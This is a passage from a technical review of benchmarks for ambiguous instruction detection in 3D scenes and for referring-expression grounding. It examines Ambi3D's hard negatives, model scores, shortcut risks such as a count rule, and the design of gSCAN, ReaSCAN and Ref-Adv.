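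Some hard negatives probably also came from ScanQA. For example, "Pick up the book that is on the nightstand" is a hard negative if the room has other books elsewhere. The number of clear instructions with several objects of the named category could therefore exceed 6,335. The experts' failures may still be useful as qualified but ambiguous instructions.

### Controls for other shortcuts

Ding and colleagues also looked for other cues, such as length, that a model could use to guess the answer. Instructions average 8.08 words, and the ambiguous and unambiguous ones have similar means and medians, so a model couldn't do well on the whole benchmark by treating short instructions as ambiguous. Length could still help with some of them, because adding detail to make an instruction clear also makes it longer, as with "the chair by the window" and "the chair". Short clear commands like "Pick up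 the backpack" could lower the average for unambiguous instructions and hide this difference.

A model might also learn that certain rooms usually go with ambiguous instructions. Ding and colleagues report that ambiguous instructions aren't concentrated in a few scenes and that their share varies widely between scenes. This is only partly reassuring, because remembering rooms helps most when the share varies a lot and wouldn't help if every room had equal numbers of ambiguous and unambiguous instructions. They also split the benchmark by scene, which is better protection because a model trains on 649 scenes and is tested on 54 it has never seen.

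They also found almost no relationship between the size of a scene and its share of ambiguous instructions, and conclude that the difficulty doesn't simply depend on things like the number of objects. But they measure size by the number of instructions written for a scene, not the number of objects in it, so the result is no evidence about the count rule. Applying the count rule to every instruction, using the object labels from *ScanNet*, would show directly how often it gives the right answer, but they don't report this check.

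The choice of words might be a more serious problem. In Ambi3D, 3,966 of the ambiguous instructions (34%) are of the attribute and spatial types, which include a qualifier, but the prompts for these types called for words like "nice", "large" and "to the left of". If the experts mostly used concrete qualifiers like "teal", a model could learn to tell ambiguous instructions from clear ones by whether the qualifier is vague or concrete, without looking at the room.

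### Letting a program place the objects

Someone writing instructions for a real room can only use the furniture already there. If the room has only one green chair, "the green chair by the window" can't test whether a model uses "by the window". A program that builds its own scenes can add another green chair elsewhere in the room.

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) built gSCAN, a simple world of this kind, in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. Most of its tests use a six-by-six grid with circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. A model reads a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and must produce the right sequence of steps. The program makes sure only one object fits the description. If the command includes a size, the program also adds an object that differs from the target in size, so "the small square" always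 comes with a larger square. It chooses the other objects largely at random.

The baseline model produced exactly the right steps for 97.7% of commands when the test was similar to the training data, but it did much worse when the test required a new combination of familiar things. In one test, the target was a circle of the second-smallest size, which the training commands never called "small", but which was the smallest circle in the grid. Accuracy fell to 35.0%. It was 53.0% for commands that also gave the colour, perhaps because the program always places two circles of that colour in the grid for these commands, one larger than the other. A model that uses the colour and shape but ignores "small" would be right about half the time, so a well-chosen distractor can show which word a model is ignoring.

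In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) pointed out that models can often ignore words in gSCAN's instructions without penalty. One gSCAN test measures whether models can understand "yellow square" after learning "yellow" and "square" separately. Both words were necessary in only 62.7% of the test items. Colour alone was enough to identify the target in another 25.2%, and shape alone in 10.6%. Checking that a description fits only one object therefore doesn't guarantee that every word in it is needed.

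Their own benchmark, ReaSCAN, uses longer commands, in which the target might have to be in the same row as one object and the same column as another. The program adds objects that a model would choose if it misunderstood part of the command. Wu and colleagues call all of these distractors, even when they have a different shape from the target. There are four kinds:

- **Attribute-based:** the program changes one word of the command, such as "cylinder" to "circle", and adds objects so that the changed command has a plausible target.
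- **Relation-based:** the object satisfies one clause of the command but not the other, for example by being in the right row and the wrong column.
- **Isomorphism-based:** the object would be the target if two of the descriptions in the command swapped places. This catches a model that ignores word order.
- **Random:** the program uses these when it can't add one of the other kinds.

Adding many similar objects makes it more likely that two of them fit the command by accident. To check for this, the program represents the grid as a graph, with objects as points and relations such as "same row" as links. It represents the command as a smaller graph and looks for matches in the grid's graph. If more than one object could be the target, it discards the grid and makes another.

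Even this doesn't make every word of every command necessary. Wu and colleagues estimate that a command with two clauses could need more than 600 distractors to test every part of it, but the grid has only 36 squares. Relation-based distractors appear in nearly all the grids for these commands, but attribute-based ones appear in only about 60%.

The table shows how often each of the two models tested produced exactly the right steps. M-LSTM is a fairly basic neural network, and GCN-LSTM represents the objects and their relations as a graph.

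| Type of command | M-LSTM | GCN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| One relative clause | 61.3% | 97.2% |
| Two relative clauses | 52.8% | 96.9% |
| Two relative clauses, random distractors only | 89.8% | 98.0% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because the commands have the same structure and only the distractors differ. M-LSTM scored 37 points lower when the distractors were chosen carefully. Its score on the harder version had a standard deviation of 14.6 points over three training runs, but that variation probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

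However, Wu and colleagues trained the models separately for each row, so the M-LSTM that scored 52.8% had also trained on the carefully chosen distractors. The result shows that these distractors made the task harder to learn, but not that a model learned a shortcut from easy grids and then failed on hard ones. Showing that would require training a model on the easy version and testing it on the hard one.

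The same distractors also lowered GCN-LSTM's score by only about one point. But it did poorly on new combinations, scoring 42.1% when the target was a red square and no red square had been a target in training. Hard distractors can expose a weakness, but they may barely affect the score of a model that doesn't have it.

Later models have improved on these low scores. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) found that a general-purpose transformer did well on most of the gSCAN tests. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) reported an average of 82.2% on ReaSCAN's seven tests of new combinations. The same model scored 99.9% when given the target's location, so almost all of the difficulty lay in finding the right object. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) reported an average of 97.5% for finding the target, but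 did not test the steps needed to reach it.

Sikarwar and colleagues also found that one of ReaSCAN's tests was unfair. It required models to distinguish "and" from "that is" as ways of joining two clauses, but both had the same effect in the training commands, so a model couldn't learn the difference. After they added training commands that showed the difference, their model scored 85.6% on even more deeply nested commands. The test was unfair even though the program had correctly checked that each command had only one target. A hard negative can likewise have the right label and still be a bad test if the model fails for an unrelated reason.

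### A recipe for the example room

A program can check exactly whether two objects are in the "same row", but it can't easily determine what counts as "by the window" in a scanned living room. In the recipe below, people make that judgement, and the distractors are chosen systematically, as in ReaSCAN.

1. Choose a category with several instances. The example room has four chairs, so "chair" is suitable and "sofa" isn't. It is also worth looking for objects that some people might include in the category, such as a stool.

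2. List the properties of each instance. Suppose that the four chairs look like this:

| Chair | Location | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | by the window | green |
| 2 | near the table | green |
| 3 | near the table | brown |
| 4 | in the corner | brown |

3. Find the smallest qualifier that fits exactly one. "Green", "brown" and "near the table" each fit two chairs, while "by the window" fits only chair 1. "Dust the chair by the window" is therefore a hard negative, and adding "green" would make it longer without making it a better test. To write a harder one, combine two properties that each fit two chairs. "Dust the green chair near the table" fits only chair 2. Chair 1 is green but in the wrong place, and chair 3 is in the right place but brown, so a model that ignores either part still has two chairs to choose from.

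4. Write the matching instruction with a qualifier that fits two. "Dust the chair near the table" fits chairs 2 and 3. It has the same verb as "Dust the chair by the window", the same number of words and the same kind of qualifier, so the wording gives little away. "Dust the nice chair" would be a worse match because of the vague adjective. The harder instruction needs a second room, in which both chairs near the table are green. Other rooms should also reverse the labels for the two phrases, so that neither phrase gives the answer away. *AmbiK Dataset of Ambiguous Tasks in Kitchen Environment* also pairs ambiguous tasks with unambiguous ones, though it describes its kitchens only in text.

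5. Have people who don't know the intended label check both instructions. Each person should see only one of the pair, because seeing them together makes the difference obvious. Ask them to mark every chair that fits the description, instead of just asking whether it is ambiguous. If they all mark chair 1 for the first instruction and chairs 2 and 3 for the second, keep the pair. If someone also marks chair 4 for "by the window", the corner is probably too close to the window. In that case, find a clearer qualifier and check it with new people, or drop both instructions and include them in the published count of discarded items.

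## How do models score on Ambi3D, and what does that say about its hard negatives?

Most of the models tested on Ambi3D give the same answer to nearly every instruction, whatever is in the room. Ding and colleagues tested ten existing models and their own system, AmbiVer, which did best but was right only about two-thirds of the time. They don't report a separate score for the hard negatives, so readers can only calculate limits on that score from the other figures.

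### Scores without training on the benchmark

The main test was zero-shot and used all 22,081 instructions. Six of the existing models were 3D LLMs, which are language models adapted to take a representation of a 3D scene as input. The other four were video models, which took eight frames from a video of the room. Ding and colleagues gave each model a definition of ambiguity and told it to answer with a single digit, 0 for unambiguous or 1 for ambiguous. The video models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no large commercial models were tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

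The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model labelled correctly. The last four columns are the four types of ambiguous instruction.

| Model | All | Clear | Instance | Attribute | Spatial | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 49.2 | 88.9 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Chat-Scene | 47.7 | 81.1 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 20.3 |
| Video-3D LLM | 50.1 | 89.7 | 12.9 | 35.8 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
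| LSceneLLM | 48.8 | 92.7 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| Robin3D | 48.5 | 94.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-3D | 64.2 | 54.3 | 59.6 | 95.6 | 62.9 | 91.0 |
| LLaVA-Video | 57.9 | 20.5 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 48.1 | 98.4 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 55.9 | 94.4 | 21.0 | 39.3 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.8 | 78.2 | 27.5 | 66.7 | 48.7 | 23.3 |
| AmbiVer | 66.2 | 67.7 | 53.6 | 87.6 | 78.1 | 58.6 |

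A program that answered "ambiguous" every time would score 52.5%, and six of the ten existing models did worse. Robin3D accepted 94.0% of the clear instructions but flagged only 7.0% of those with instance ambiguity, such as "dust the chair" in a room with four chairs. LLaVA-Video, by contrast, flagged 90.4% of the instance-ambiguous instructions but accepted only 20.5% of the clear ones, so a robot that relied on it would question most clear instructions.

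These models make different errors from those the count rule would produce. A model that followed the count rule and had a good view of the room would catch nearly all the instance-ambiguous instructions, because each names a category with several instances. Robin3D missed 93% of them. LLaVA-Video caught most of them, but it also rejected 79.5% of the clear instructions. Hard negatives make up at most about 60% of the clear instructions. Even if LLaVA-Video rejected all of them, it must also have rejected about half of the ordinary clear instructions, most of which the count rule would accept.

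The scores by type suggest that models may be using another shortcut, the wording of the instruction. LLaVA-3D caught 95.6% of attribute-ambiguous instructions and 91.0% of action-ambiguous ones, but only 59.6% of instance-ambiguous ones. A model can often spot a vague adjective like "nice" or a vague verb like "adjust" without looking at the room, but "dust the chair" is ambiguous only if the room has several chairs. Qwen3-VL and AmbiVer also did much better on attribute ambiguity than on instance ambiguity.

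### Telling the two kinds apart

To separate how well a model distinguishes ambiguous from clear instructions from its bias towards one answer, we can calculate d′ and the criterion. The hit rate is the average over the four ambiguous types, weighted by the number of instructions of each type. For AmbiVer it is

(0.5357 × 5,333 + 0.8755 × 2,216 + 0.7806 × 1,750 + 0.5860 × 2,302) / 11,601 = 64.8%

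AmbiVer's false-alarm rate is 100% − 67.7% = 32.3%, so its d′ is z(0.648) − z(0.323) = 0.38 + 0.46 = 0.84. Here are the results for AmbiVer and seven of the other models:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-Scene | 17.6% | 18.9% | −0.05 | 0.91 |
| Robin3D | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.11 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.22 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.4% | 21.8% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
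| LLaVA-Video | 91.6% | 79.5% | 0.56 | −1.10 |
| LLaVA-3D | 73.2% | 45.7% | 0.73 | −0.26 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 21.1% | 5.6% | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| AmbiVer | 64.8% | 32.3% | 0.84 | 0.04 |

None of them reaches a d′ of 1. Chat-Scene was slightly more likely to call a clear instruction ambiguous than an ambiguous one.

InternVL-3.5 looks much better here than in the first table. Its accuracy is ten points below AmbiVer's, but its d′ is almost the same. A d′ of 0.79 would give an accuracy of about 65% with no bias towards either answer, so most of AmbiVer's lead seems to come from answering "ambiguous" more often. If we count only the instance-ambiguous instructions as hits, InternVL-3.5 is ahead, with a d′ of 0.78 against 0.55 for AmbiVer. Hard negatives imitate instance ambiguity, so this comparison is arguably more relevant to them than overall accuracy.

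### How replies became labels

Part of the lean towards "unambiguous" may come from the program that converted the existing models' replies into labels. Ding and colleagues report that some models occasionally wrote sentences instead of a digit. When the program found no digit, it went through these steps:

1. If the reply contained "unambiguous", "not ambiguous", "clear", "specific", "precise" or "definite", the label was "unambiguous".
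2. Otherwise, if it contained "ambiguous", "unclear", "vague", "confusing", "uncertain" or "multiple", the label was "ambiguous".
3. If it contained none of these, the label was "unambiguous".

The published algorithm doesn't specify whether the keywords have to be whole words. If they don't, the program would find "clear" inside "unclear" and count "The instruction is unclear" as a vote for "unambiguous". Even with whole words, it would misread "This is not clear" and "Please be more specific". It would also label the reply "Which chair do you mean?" as "unambiguous", although a robot should ask that question when an instruction is ambiguous.

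All these mistakes raise a model's score on clear instructions, including hard negatives, and lower its score on ambiguous ones. AmbiVer avoids them because it returns its label in a fixed field. Ding and colleagues don't report how many replies lacked a digit, so the effect could range from trivial to large. The mistakes can't explain LLaVA-Video's results, since that model tends to answer "ambiguous".

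Other evidence suggests that at least two of the models really do overlook ambiguity. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, gave 3D-LLM and Chat-Scene a scene and a question and let them reply freely. Some questions named only a category that fit several objects, such as one asking where the window was in a room with two windows. To pass, a model had to ask which object was meant or list the candidates, without making unsupported claims about the scene. Three language models judged the replies. 3D-LLM passed on 0.5% of these questions and Chat-Scene on 9.2%, compared with 47.1% and 51.5% of ordinary answerable questions. Replying this way is harder than choosing between 0 and 1, but the scoring doesn't depend on a keyword search.

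### The missing score

Let a be the published accuracy on all clear instructions, w the share of them that are hard negatives, h the accuracy on hard negatives and o the accuracy on ordinary ones like "pick up the backpack". Then

a = w × h + (1 − w) × o

We know a, and we know roughly what w is. For a given a, h is lowest if the model got every ordinary clear instruction right (o = 1) and highest if it got them all wrong (o = 0). That gives

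(a − (1 − w)) / w ≤ h ≤ a / w

where any limit below 0 becomes 0 and any limit above 1 becomes 1. The benchmark probably has between 2,256 and 6,335 confirmed hard negatives among its 10,480 clear instructions, so w is between 0.22 and 0.60. The next table gives the possible range of h at both ends, and also for the intermediate estimate of 4,560 hard negatives.

| Model | Accuracy on all clear instructions | If 2,256 are hard negatives | If 4,560 are | If 6,335 are |
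|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 98.4% | 92–100% | 96–100% | 97–100% |
| Robin3D | 94.0% | 72–100% | 86–100% | 90–100% |
| AmbiVer | 67.7% | 0–100% | 26–100% | 47–100% |
| LLaVA-3D | 54.3% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 24–90% |
| LLaVA-Video | 20.5% | 0–95% | 0–47% | 0–34% |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video must have got at least 92% of the hard negatives right, but it also accepted 97% of the ambiguous instructions, so this doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. A score on hard negatives would be informative for AmbiVer, but the published figures allow anything from getting all 6,335 right to getting more than half wrong. The true score is probably somewhere in between.

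A breakdown by source would mostly solve the problem, since Ding and colleagues know which instructions the experts wrote. Anyone with the data and the models' answers could produce it. The paper's abstract describes the dataset and code as available, but Ding and colleagues write on their project page that both "will be made publicly available", and no public copy seems to exist as of December 2026. In the eleven months since Ding, Tang and Li (2026) published the first version of their paper as *Open-Vocabulary 3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, no later paper appears to have reported separate scores by source. Zhao and colleagues cite Ambi3D but test models on their own questions.

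### What would the count rule score?

We can also ask how well a model could do on Ambi3D while failing every hard negative. Suppose that a program applies the count rule perfectly, using the correct number of objects in each room, and that three things are true of the benchmark:

- All instructions with instance, attribute or spatial ambiguity name a category with several instances. The program gets these 9,299 right.
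- All instructions with action ambiguity name an object that is the only one of its kind. The program gets these 2,302 wrong.
- All clear instructions other than hard negatives name an object that is the only one of its kind. The program gets these right.

With n hard negatives, its accuracy is

(9,299 + 10,480 − n) / 22,081

The count rule would score 79% with 2,256 hard negatives, 69% with 4,560 and 61% with 6,335. AmbiVer had the highest zero-shot score, 66.2%. The count rule would beat it if there were fewer than about 5,170 hard negatives, even though the rule uses only the object's name, such as "chair", from each instruction.

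The assumptions are rough. "Adjust the pillow on the bed" has action ambiguity, but the room may well have several pillows, and the count rule would then give the right answer for the wrong reason. If this happened for half of the action-ambiguous instructions, the estimates would rise by about 5 points. Some ordinary clear instructions probably name one of several objects, and if half of them did, the 79% estimate would fall to 61%.

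A model could also combine the count rule with a list of vague verbs. If it then flagged every action-ambiguous instruction without rejecting any additional clear ones, it would score between 71% and 90%.

None of this is evidence that any tested model uses the count rule. Real models have to find the objects in images and may miscount them, so a model that relied on the rule would score lower than these estimates.

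### How AmbiVer reaches a verdict

AmbiVer works in two stages. The first finds the objects that the instruction might refer to, and the second gives them to a vision-language model (VLM), which decides whether the instruction is ambiguous. For "dust the chair by the window", the process would go roughly like this:

1. A grammar parser splits the instruction into an action ("dust"), a target ("chair") and a relation ("by the window").
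2. The system picks about 100 frames from a video of the room, and an object detector searches each one for chairs.
3. The same chair appears in many frames, so the system has to merge the detections. It draws a line from each camera position through the detected chair. Two detections count as one chair if their lines pass within 30 centimetres of each other at an angle of no more than 60 degrees and the chair's apparent size in the two frames is similar enough.
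4. It keeps up to six chairs, chooses the best picture of each and makes a map of the room as seen from above.
5. The VLM, a version of Qwen3-VL, receives the instruction, its parsed parts, the map and the chair pictures. It returns a label, an explanation and, if necessary, a question for the user.

The detector searches only for the target, so the first stage produces something close to a count of the chairs. The VLM then has to use the map and the pictures to work out which one is by the window. If it ignored the qualifier, AmbiVer would be following the count rule. The prompt discourages this by defining instance ambiguity as several objects matching the target when location or context can't identify one. The existing models received the same definition.

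In a meeting room with twelve chairs, the limit of six could exclude the one by the window from the VLM's input, because the system ranks chairs by the detector's confidence.

### What happens when parts are missing

Ding and colleagues also ran AmbiVer with parts removed. Besides accuracy, they report macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for each label. For each label,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

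where "correct" is the number of instructions with that label that the model got right, and "errors" is the total number of mistakes on the whole benchmark. A macro-F1 well below the accuracy means that the model favours one answer.

| Version of AmbiVer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Without pictures of individual objects | 60.7% | 59.8% |
| Without merging repeated views | 58.6% | 53.6% |
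| Without the map | 57.0% | 45.2% |
| Without any images or map | 54.0% | 53.8% |

Without merging, AmbiVer's accuracy fell by nearly 8 points. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the VLM mistaking several pictures of one object for several objects, and so judging clear instructions to be ambiguous. They don't publish separate scores for ambiguous and clear instructions, but only two pairs of scores fit the accuracy and macro-F1. Either AmbiVer caught about 87% of the ambiguous instructions and accepted only 27% of the clear ones, or it caught 25% and accepted 96%. Only the first pair fits their explanation, and it would mean that accuracy on clear instructions fell from 68% to 27%.

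This shows that the apparent number of objects strongly affects AmbiVer's answers, but it doesn't show that AmbiVer uses the count rule. If the VLM receives three pictures of the same chair by the window and takes them for three chairs, all three fit "the chair by the window", and even a perfect check of the referent would find the instruction ambiguous. A model that uses every word of the instruction can therefore still fail a hard negative because it misperceives the scene.

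Removing the map had a larger effect. AmbiVer then caught 98% of the ambiguous instructions but accepted only 11% of the clear ones. By the same reasoning as before, it got at most 52% of the hard negatives right if there are 2,256 of them, and at most 19% if there are 6,335. Ding and colleagues explain that the VLM couldn't confirm that an object was unique or check spatial relations without seeing the room's layout. That makes sense for "the chair by the window", since a close picture of a chair may not include the window. But AmbiVer called nearly everything ambiguous without the map, so it must have rejected many ordinary instructions too.

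Given only the instruction text, AmbiVer's VLM scored 54.0%, barely above the 52.5% for always answering "ambiguous", so an untrained model gets little overall benefit from the wording. Giving Qwen3-VL eight video frames raised the score only to 56.8%, while AmbiVer's selected pictures and map raised it to 66.2%. The choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than simply having images.

These calculations rely on the published figures, some of which must be wrong. With two labels, macro-F1 can never be higher than accuracy, but it is higher for two versions of AmbiVer that are not in the table above and for two of the fine-tuned models. For example, the AmbiVer version that chose its video frames at regular intervals has an accuracy of 62.0% and a macro-F1 of 63.4%. These may be copying errors, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between versions.

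### Examples of false alarms

Ding and colleagues describe AmbiVer as sometimes too cautious and give two examples of clear instructions that it called ambiguous. One is "turn on the smallest monitor", for a scene in which only one monitor fits the description. If the scene has several monitors, as "smallest" suggests, this instruction is a hard negative by the definition used here, and the error is the closest thing to a published failure on a hard negative. AmbiVer may have reacted to the number of monitors or been unable to compare their sizes in separate pictures. The other example is "clean the floor", where there is presumably only one floor. That instruction would be clear under both the count rule and the prompt's definition, so AmbiVer must have had some other difficulty.

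The main examples of AmbiVer's successes include one clear instruction, "Pick up the backpack", which refers to the only backpack in the scene. None of these examples involves a hard negative.

### Scores after training

Ding and colleagues then fine-tuned the ten existing models on Ambi3D's training set and tested them on the 54 held-out scenes. Their accuracy rose, ranging from 76.9% for InternVL-3.5 to 82.8% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. AmbiVer scored 84.8%.

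The training must have done more than correct the models' biases. LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a zero-shot d′ of 0.22, which would give an accuracy of only about 54% even with no bias. Reaching 82.8% after training requires a d′ of about 1.9, so the model must have learned to use new information, which could be the objects in the room or patterns in the wording.

Judging by their scores, the fine-tuned models could still be using the count rule. A perfect count rule would score up to 79% on the whole benchmark, and adding a list of vague verbs could raise this to 90%, though the figures for the 54 test scenes may differ. Ding and colleagues don't break down the fine-tuned scores by type, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining mistakes are false alarms.

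AmbiVer's 84.8% on the test scenes is hard to compare with the other scores. The paper presents AmbiVer as zero-shot and describes fine-tuning only for the existing models. But AmbiVer scored 66.2% on the whole benchmark, which includes the test scenes, so without extra training it must have scored about 64% on the rest. That 20-point gap would be very surprising, because there is no obvious reason for the 54 test scenes to be so much easier. More likely, Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned AmbiVer's VLM or changed AmbiVer in some other way.

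AmbiVer's 2-point lead over LLaVA-NeXT-Video on 2,131 instructions is also uncertain. The margin of error is about 2.2 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and accounting for the clustering of instructions by room would probably widen it.

### A test in different scenes

Ding and colleagues also wrote 2,079 instructions for seven scenes from Mip-NeRF 360, a dataset in which the camera circles the middle of each scene. Three scenes are outdoors, including a garden, and four are indoors, including a kitchen. Their annotators checked the labels the same way as for Ambi3D. AmbiVer's zero-shot accuracy averaged 71.5%, compared with 64.1% for LSceneLLM, the best existing model.

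Of these instructions, 1,337 are clear and 742 are ambiguous, so always answering "unambiguous" would score 64.3%. None of the existing models beat that. Their ranking also differs from the one on Ambi3D. LLaVA-3D, the best existing model on Ambi3D, fell from 64.2% to 44.9%. LLaVA-Video, which calls most instructions ambiguous, came last with 38.9%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which accepts nearly every instruction as clear, rose from 48.1% to 62.0%. Much of this change probably reflects the models' biases and the different mix of labels more than how well they understood the new scenes.

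AmbiVer's result is more impressive because it is 7 points better than always giving the more common answer. But we can learn almost nothing from it about hard negatives. Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the clear instructions name one of several similar objects. In the ambiguous instructions, the ambiguity is nearly always spatial. Only three involve texture or instance ambiguity, so the test has hardly any instructions like "dust the chair", which the count rule gets right.

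## How well do models pick out one object among others of its kind in images?

Models usually pick out the right object in a photograph if a short description clearly sets it apart from others of its kind. Many now score above 90% on RefCOCO, the best-known benchmark for this task. They do much worse when a second object nearly fits the description. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around such cases, and the larger models score roughly 50–68% on it.

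### Choosing a chair instead of judging the instruction

Researchers call the task referring expression comprehension. A model receives a picture and a description, such as "the chair by the window", and must return the coordinates of a box around the object. Most of the work uses photographs, though 3D versions such as ReferIt3D exist. To mark an answer, researchers compare the model's box with the correct one by calculating the intersection over union (IoU):

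IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

An answer normally counts as correct if the IoU between its box and the correct box is at least 0.5. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still pass, but a box around another object of the same kind almost always fails.

The description fits only one object although the picture has several of that category, as in a hard negative, but the model has to answer by drawing a box. In one respect, this is a stricter test of whether the model uses the qualifier. A model can get every hard negative right on Ambi3D by calling every instruction clear, but here it has to choose one chair. If it recognised chairs but ignored "by the window", it would be right 25% of the time in the example room.

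Box scoring is also more lenient because a model only has to pick the chair that fits best. To call the instruction clear, it must also rule out the second-best chair. So a model could box the right chair every time and still ask "Which chair?" when given the option. It could also box a chair for "the chair near the table" without detecting that two fit. Box scores therefore can't measure false alarms. But a low score suggests a model will do badly on hard negatives, since a model that can't find the chair by the window has no good basis for calling the instruction clear.

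### What early systems could do without the description

RefCOCO and two related benchmarks, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, contain people's descriptions of objects in everyday photographs. The descriptions average 3.6 words in the first two and 8.4 in RefCOCOg. RefCOCOg uses objects that share the picture with others of the same type, usually two to four in all, so that naming the category isn't enough.

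Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) found in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition* that this choice gave away part of the answer. Objects in some categories rarely appear more than once in a photograph, so they were rarely the target. A system could therefore rule out the only bench in a picture without reading the description. For 43 of the 90 categories, fewer than 1% of the objects in the pictures were targets.

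To see how far this would go, they trained one simple system on the pictures alone, then added a second step that used the description only to work out the object's category. Each system chose from a list of boxes already drawn correctly around objects, which is easier than drawing a box itself.

| System | Target is the first choice | Target is in the first two | Target is in the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
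| Random choice | 20.4% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Picture only | 40.1% | 71.2% | 86.6% |
| Picture and category | 48.8% | 84.2% | 95.3% |
| CMN, with the full description | 70.5% | 92.6% | 97.9% |

The 84.2% top-two accuracy mostly reflects how few distractors there were. RefCOCOg averages 1.64 distractors per picture, or 2.64 objects of the target's category. If every picture has two, three or four such objects, a system that knows the category and guesses will have the target in its first two choices 79–84% of the time. First-choice accuracy is more informative. Guessing within the category would be right 39–42% of the time, so the system's 48.8% suggests that it had also learned which objects people tend to describe, perhaps the large or central ones. CMN, one of the best systems at the time, scored 22 points higher than this system, so it must have used more of the description than the category.

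CMN apparently made little use of the relations between objects, even though its designers built it to handle them. When Cirik and colleagues retrained it on descriptions with the words in random order, its accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 67.5%. With only the nouns and adjectives, it scored 68.7%. This reduces "by the window" to "window", which may still be enough to pick out the right chair in a picture with few chairs.

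People can also identify the right object without word order. In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in each description in RefCOCOg's test set and showed the result to five people. For 83.7% of the descriptions, at least three of the five chose the right object. The researchers put these 8,034 descriptions in a set called Ref-Easy and the other 1,568 in Ref-Hard.

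They then had people rewrite the Ref-Hard descriptions to refer to a different object, while keeping most of the words. The new target was the object that people most often confused with the original one when the words were shuffled. For example, "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". The researchers called the 3,704 new descriptions Ref-Adv, a name that Dong, Yang and colleagues later gave to their unrelated benchmark. The table lists them as "rewritten" to avoid confusion.

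| | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| CMN | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| MattNet | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| ViLBERT | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| People (100 descriptions each) | 98% | 95% | 96% |

CMN did almost as well on Ref-Hard as on Ref-Easy, but it lost 19 points when the same words referred to a different object, which suggests that it relied on a shortcut. ViLBERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, lost only one point from this change. However, it scored 14 points lower on Ref-Hard than on Ref-Easy, so it had trouble with the Ref-Hard descriptions whichever object they referred to.

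The rewritten set is only a partial match for hard negatives. In the example with the bike and the car, the new target belongs to another category, so a model could succeed by looking for whichever object the description mentions first. Changing "A giraffe eating leaves off the tree" to "The giraffe that is not eating leaves off the tree" is a closer match, because a model has to choose between two giraffes.

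### How Ref-Adv makes the other objects matter

Ref-Adv (2026) has 5,000 targets in 2,833 photographs, each with at least two distractors. It averages 4.01 distractors, almost the same as RefCOCO's 3.99. A few crowded pictures seem to raise RefCOCO's average, since Dong, Yang and colleagues report that most cases in the older benchmarks have just one distractor. The more important difference is that every Ref-Adv picture contains a hard distractor.

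GPT-4o wrote about 4,000 of the descriptions, and people wrote the rest. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for a description, it tended to include far more detail than necessary, and a model could then find the target from any one of several details. They therefore split the job into two steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a picture with numbered objects of one category and picks out the two that look most alike. It lists two ways to tell this pair from the other objects and four ways to tell the pair apart.
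2. It combines one detail of each kind into a description of the target. It can either state what is true of the target or deny what is true of its lookalike.

In the example room, suppose the two chairs near the table look most alike, except that one is green and the other brown. "Near the table" separates the pair from the rest, and "green" separates one from the other. The green chair can then be described as "the green chair near the table" or "the chair near the table that isn't brown". The brown chair near the table is the hard distractor.

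Three annotators checked each description. They first tried to find the object, then looked at the correct answer and could change their minds. The researchers kept a description only if all three agreed that it was correct and unambiguous and that the picture contained a hard distractor. Only 18.7% of GPT-4o's descriptions passed. A correct description also failed if the picture had no hard distractor, so GPT-4o may have made fewer mistakes than the low pass rate suggests.

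The annotators could look at the answer before deciding, so their agreement doesn't measure how often people would find the object unaided. Dong, Yang and colleagues give no human score, so we don't know how far 68% is from what people can do.

### Scores on RefCOCO and Ref-Adv

A good score on RefCOCO is a poor guide to a model's score on Ref-Adv. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of models on both benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, including those for the paper's own system, also called ReferFlow. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

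| Model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 87.4% | 78.1% | 84.9% | 42.5% |
| Youtu-VL, 4B | 93.2% | 89.8% | 92.6% | 48.5% |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 90.4% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 57.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, 9B | 88.1% | 80.0% | 88.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 90.1% | 83.5% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
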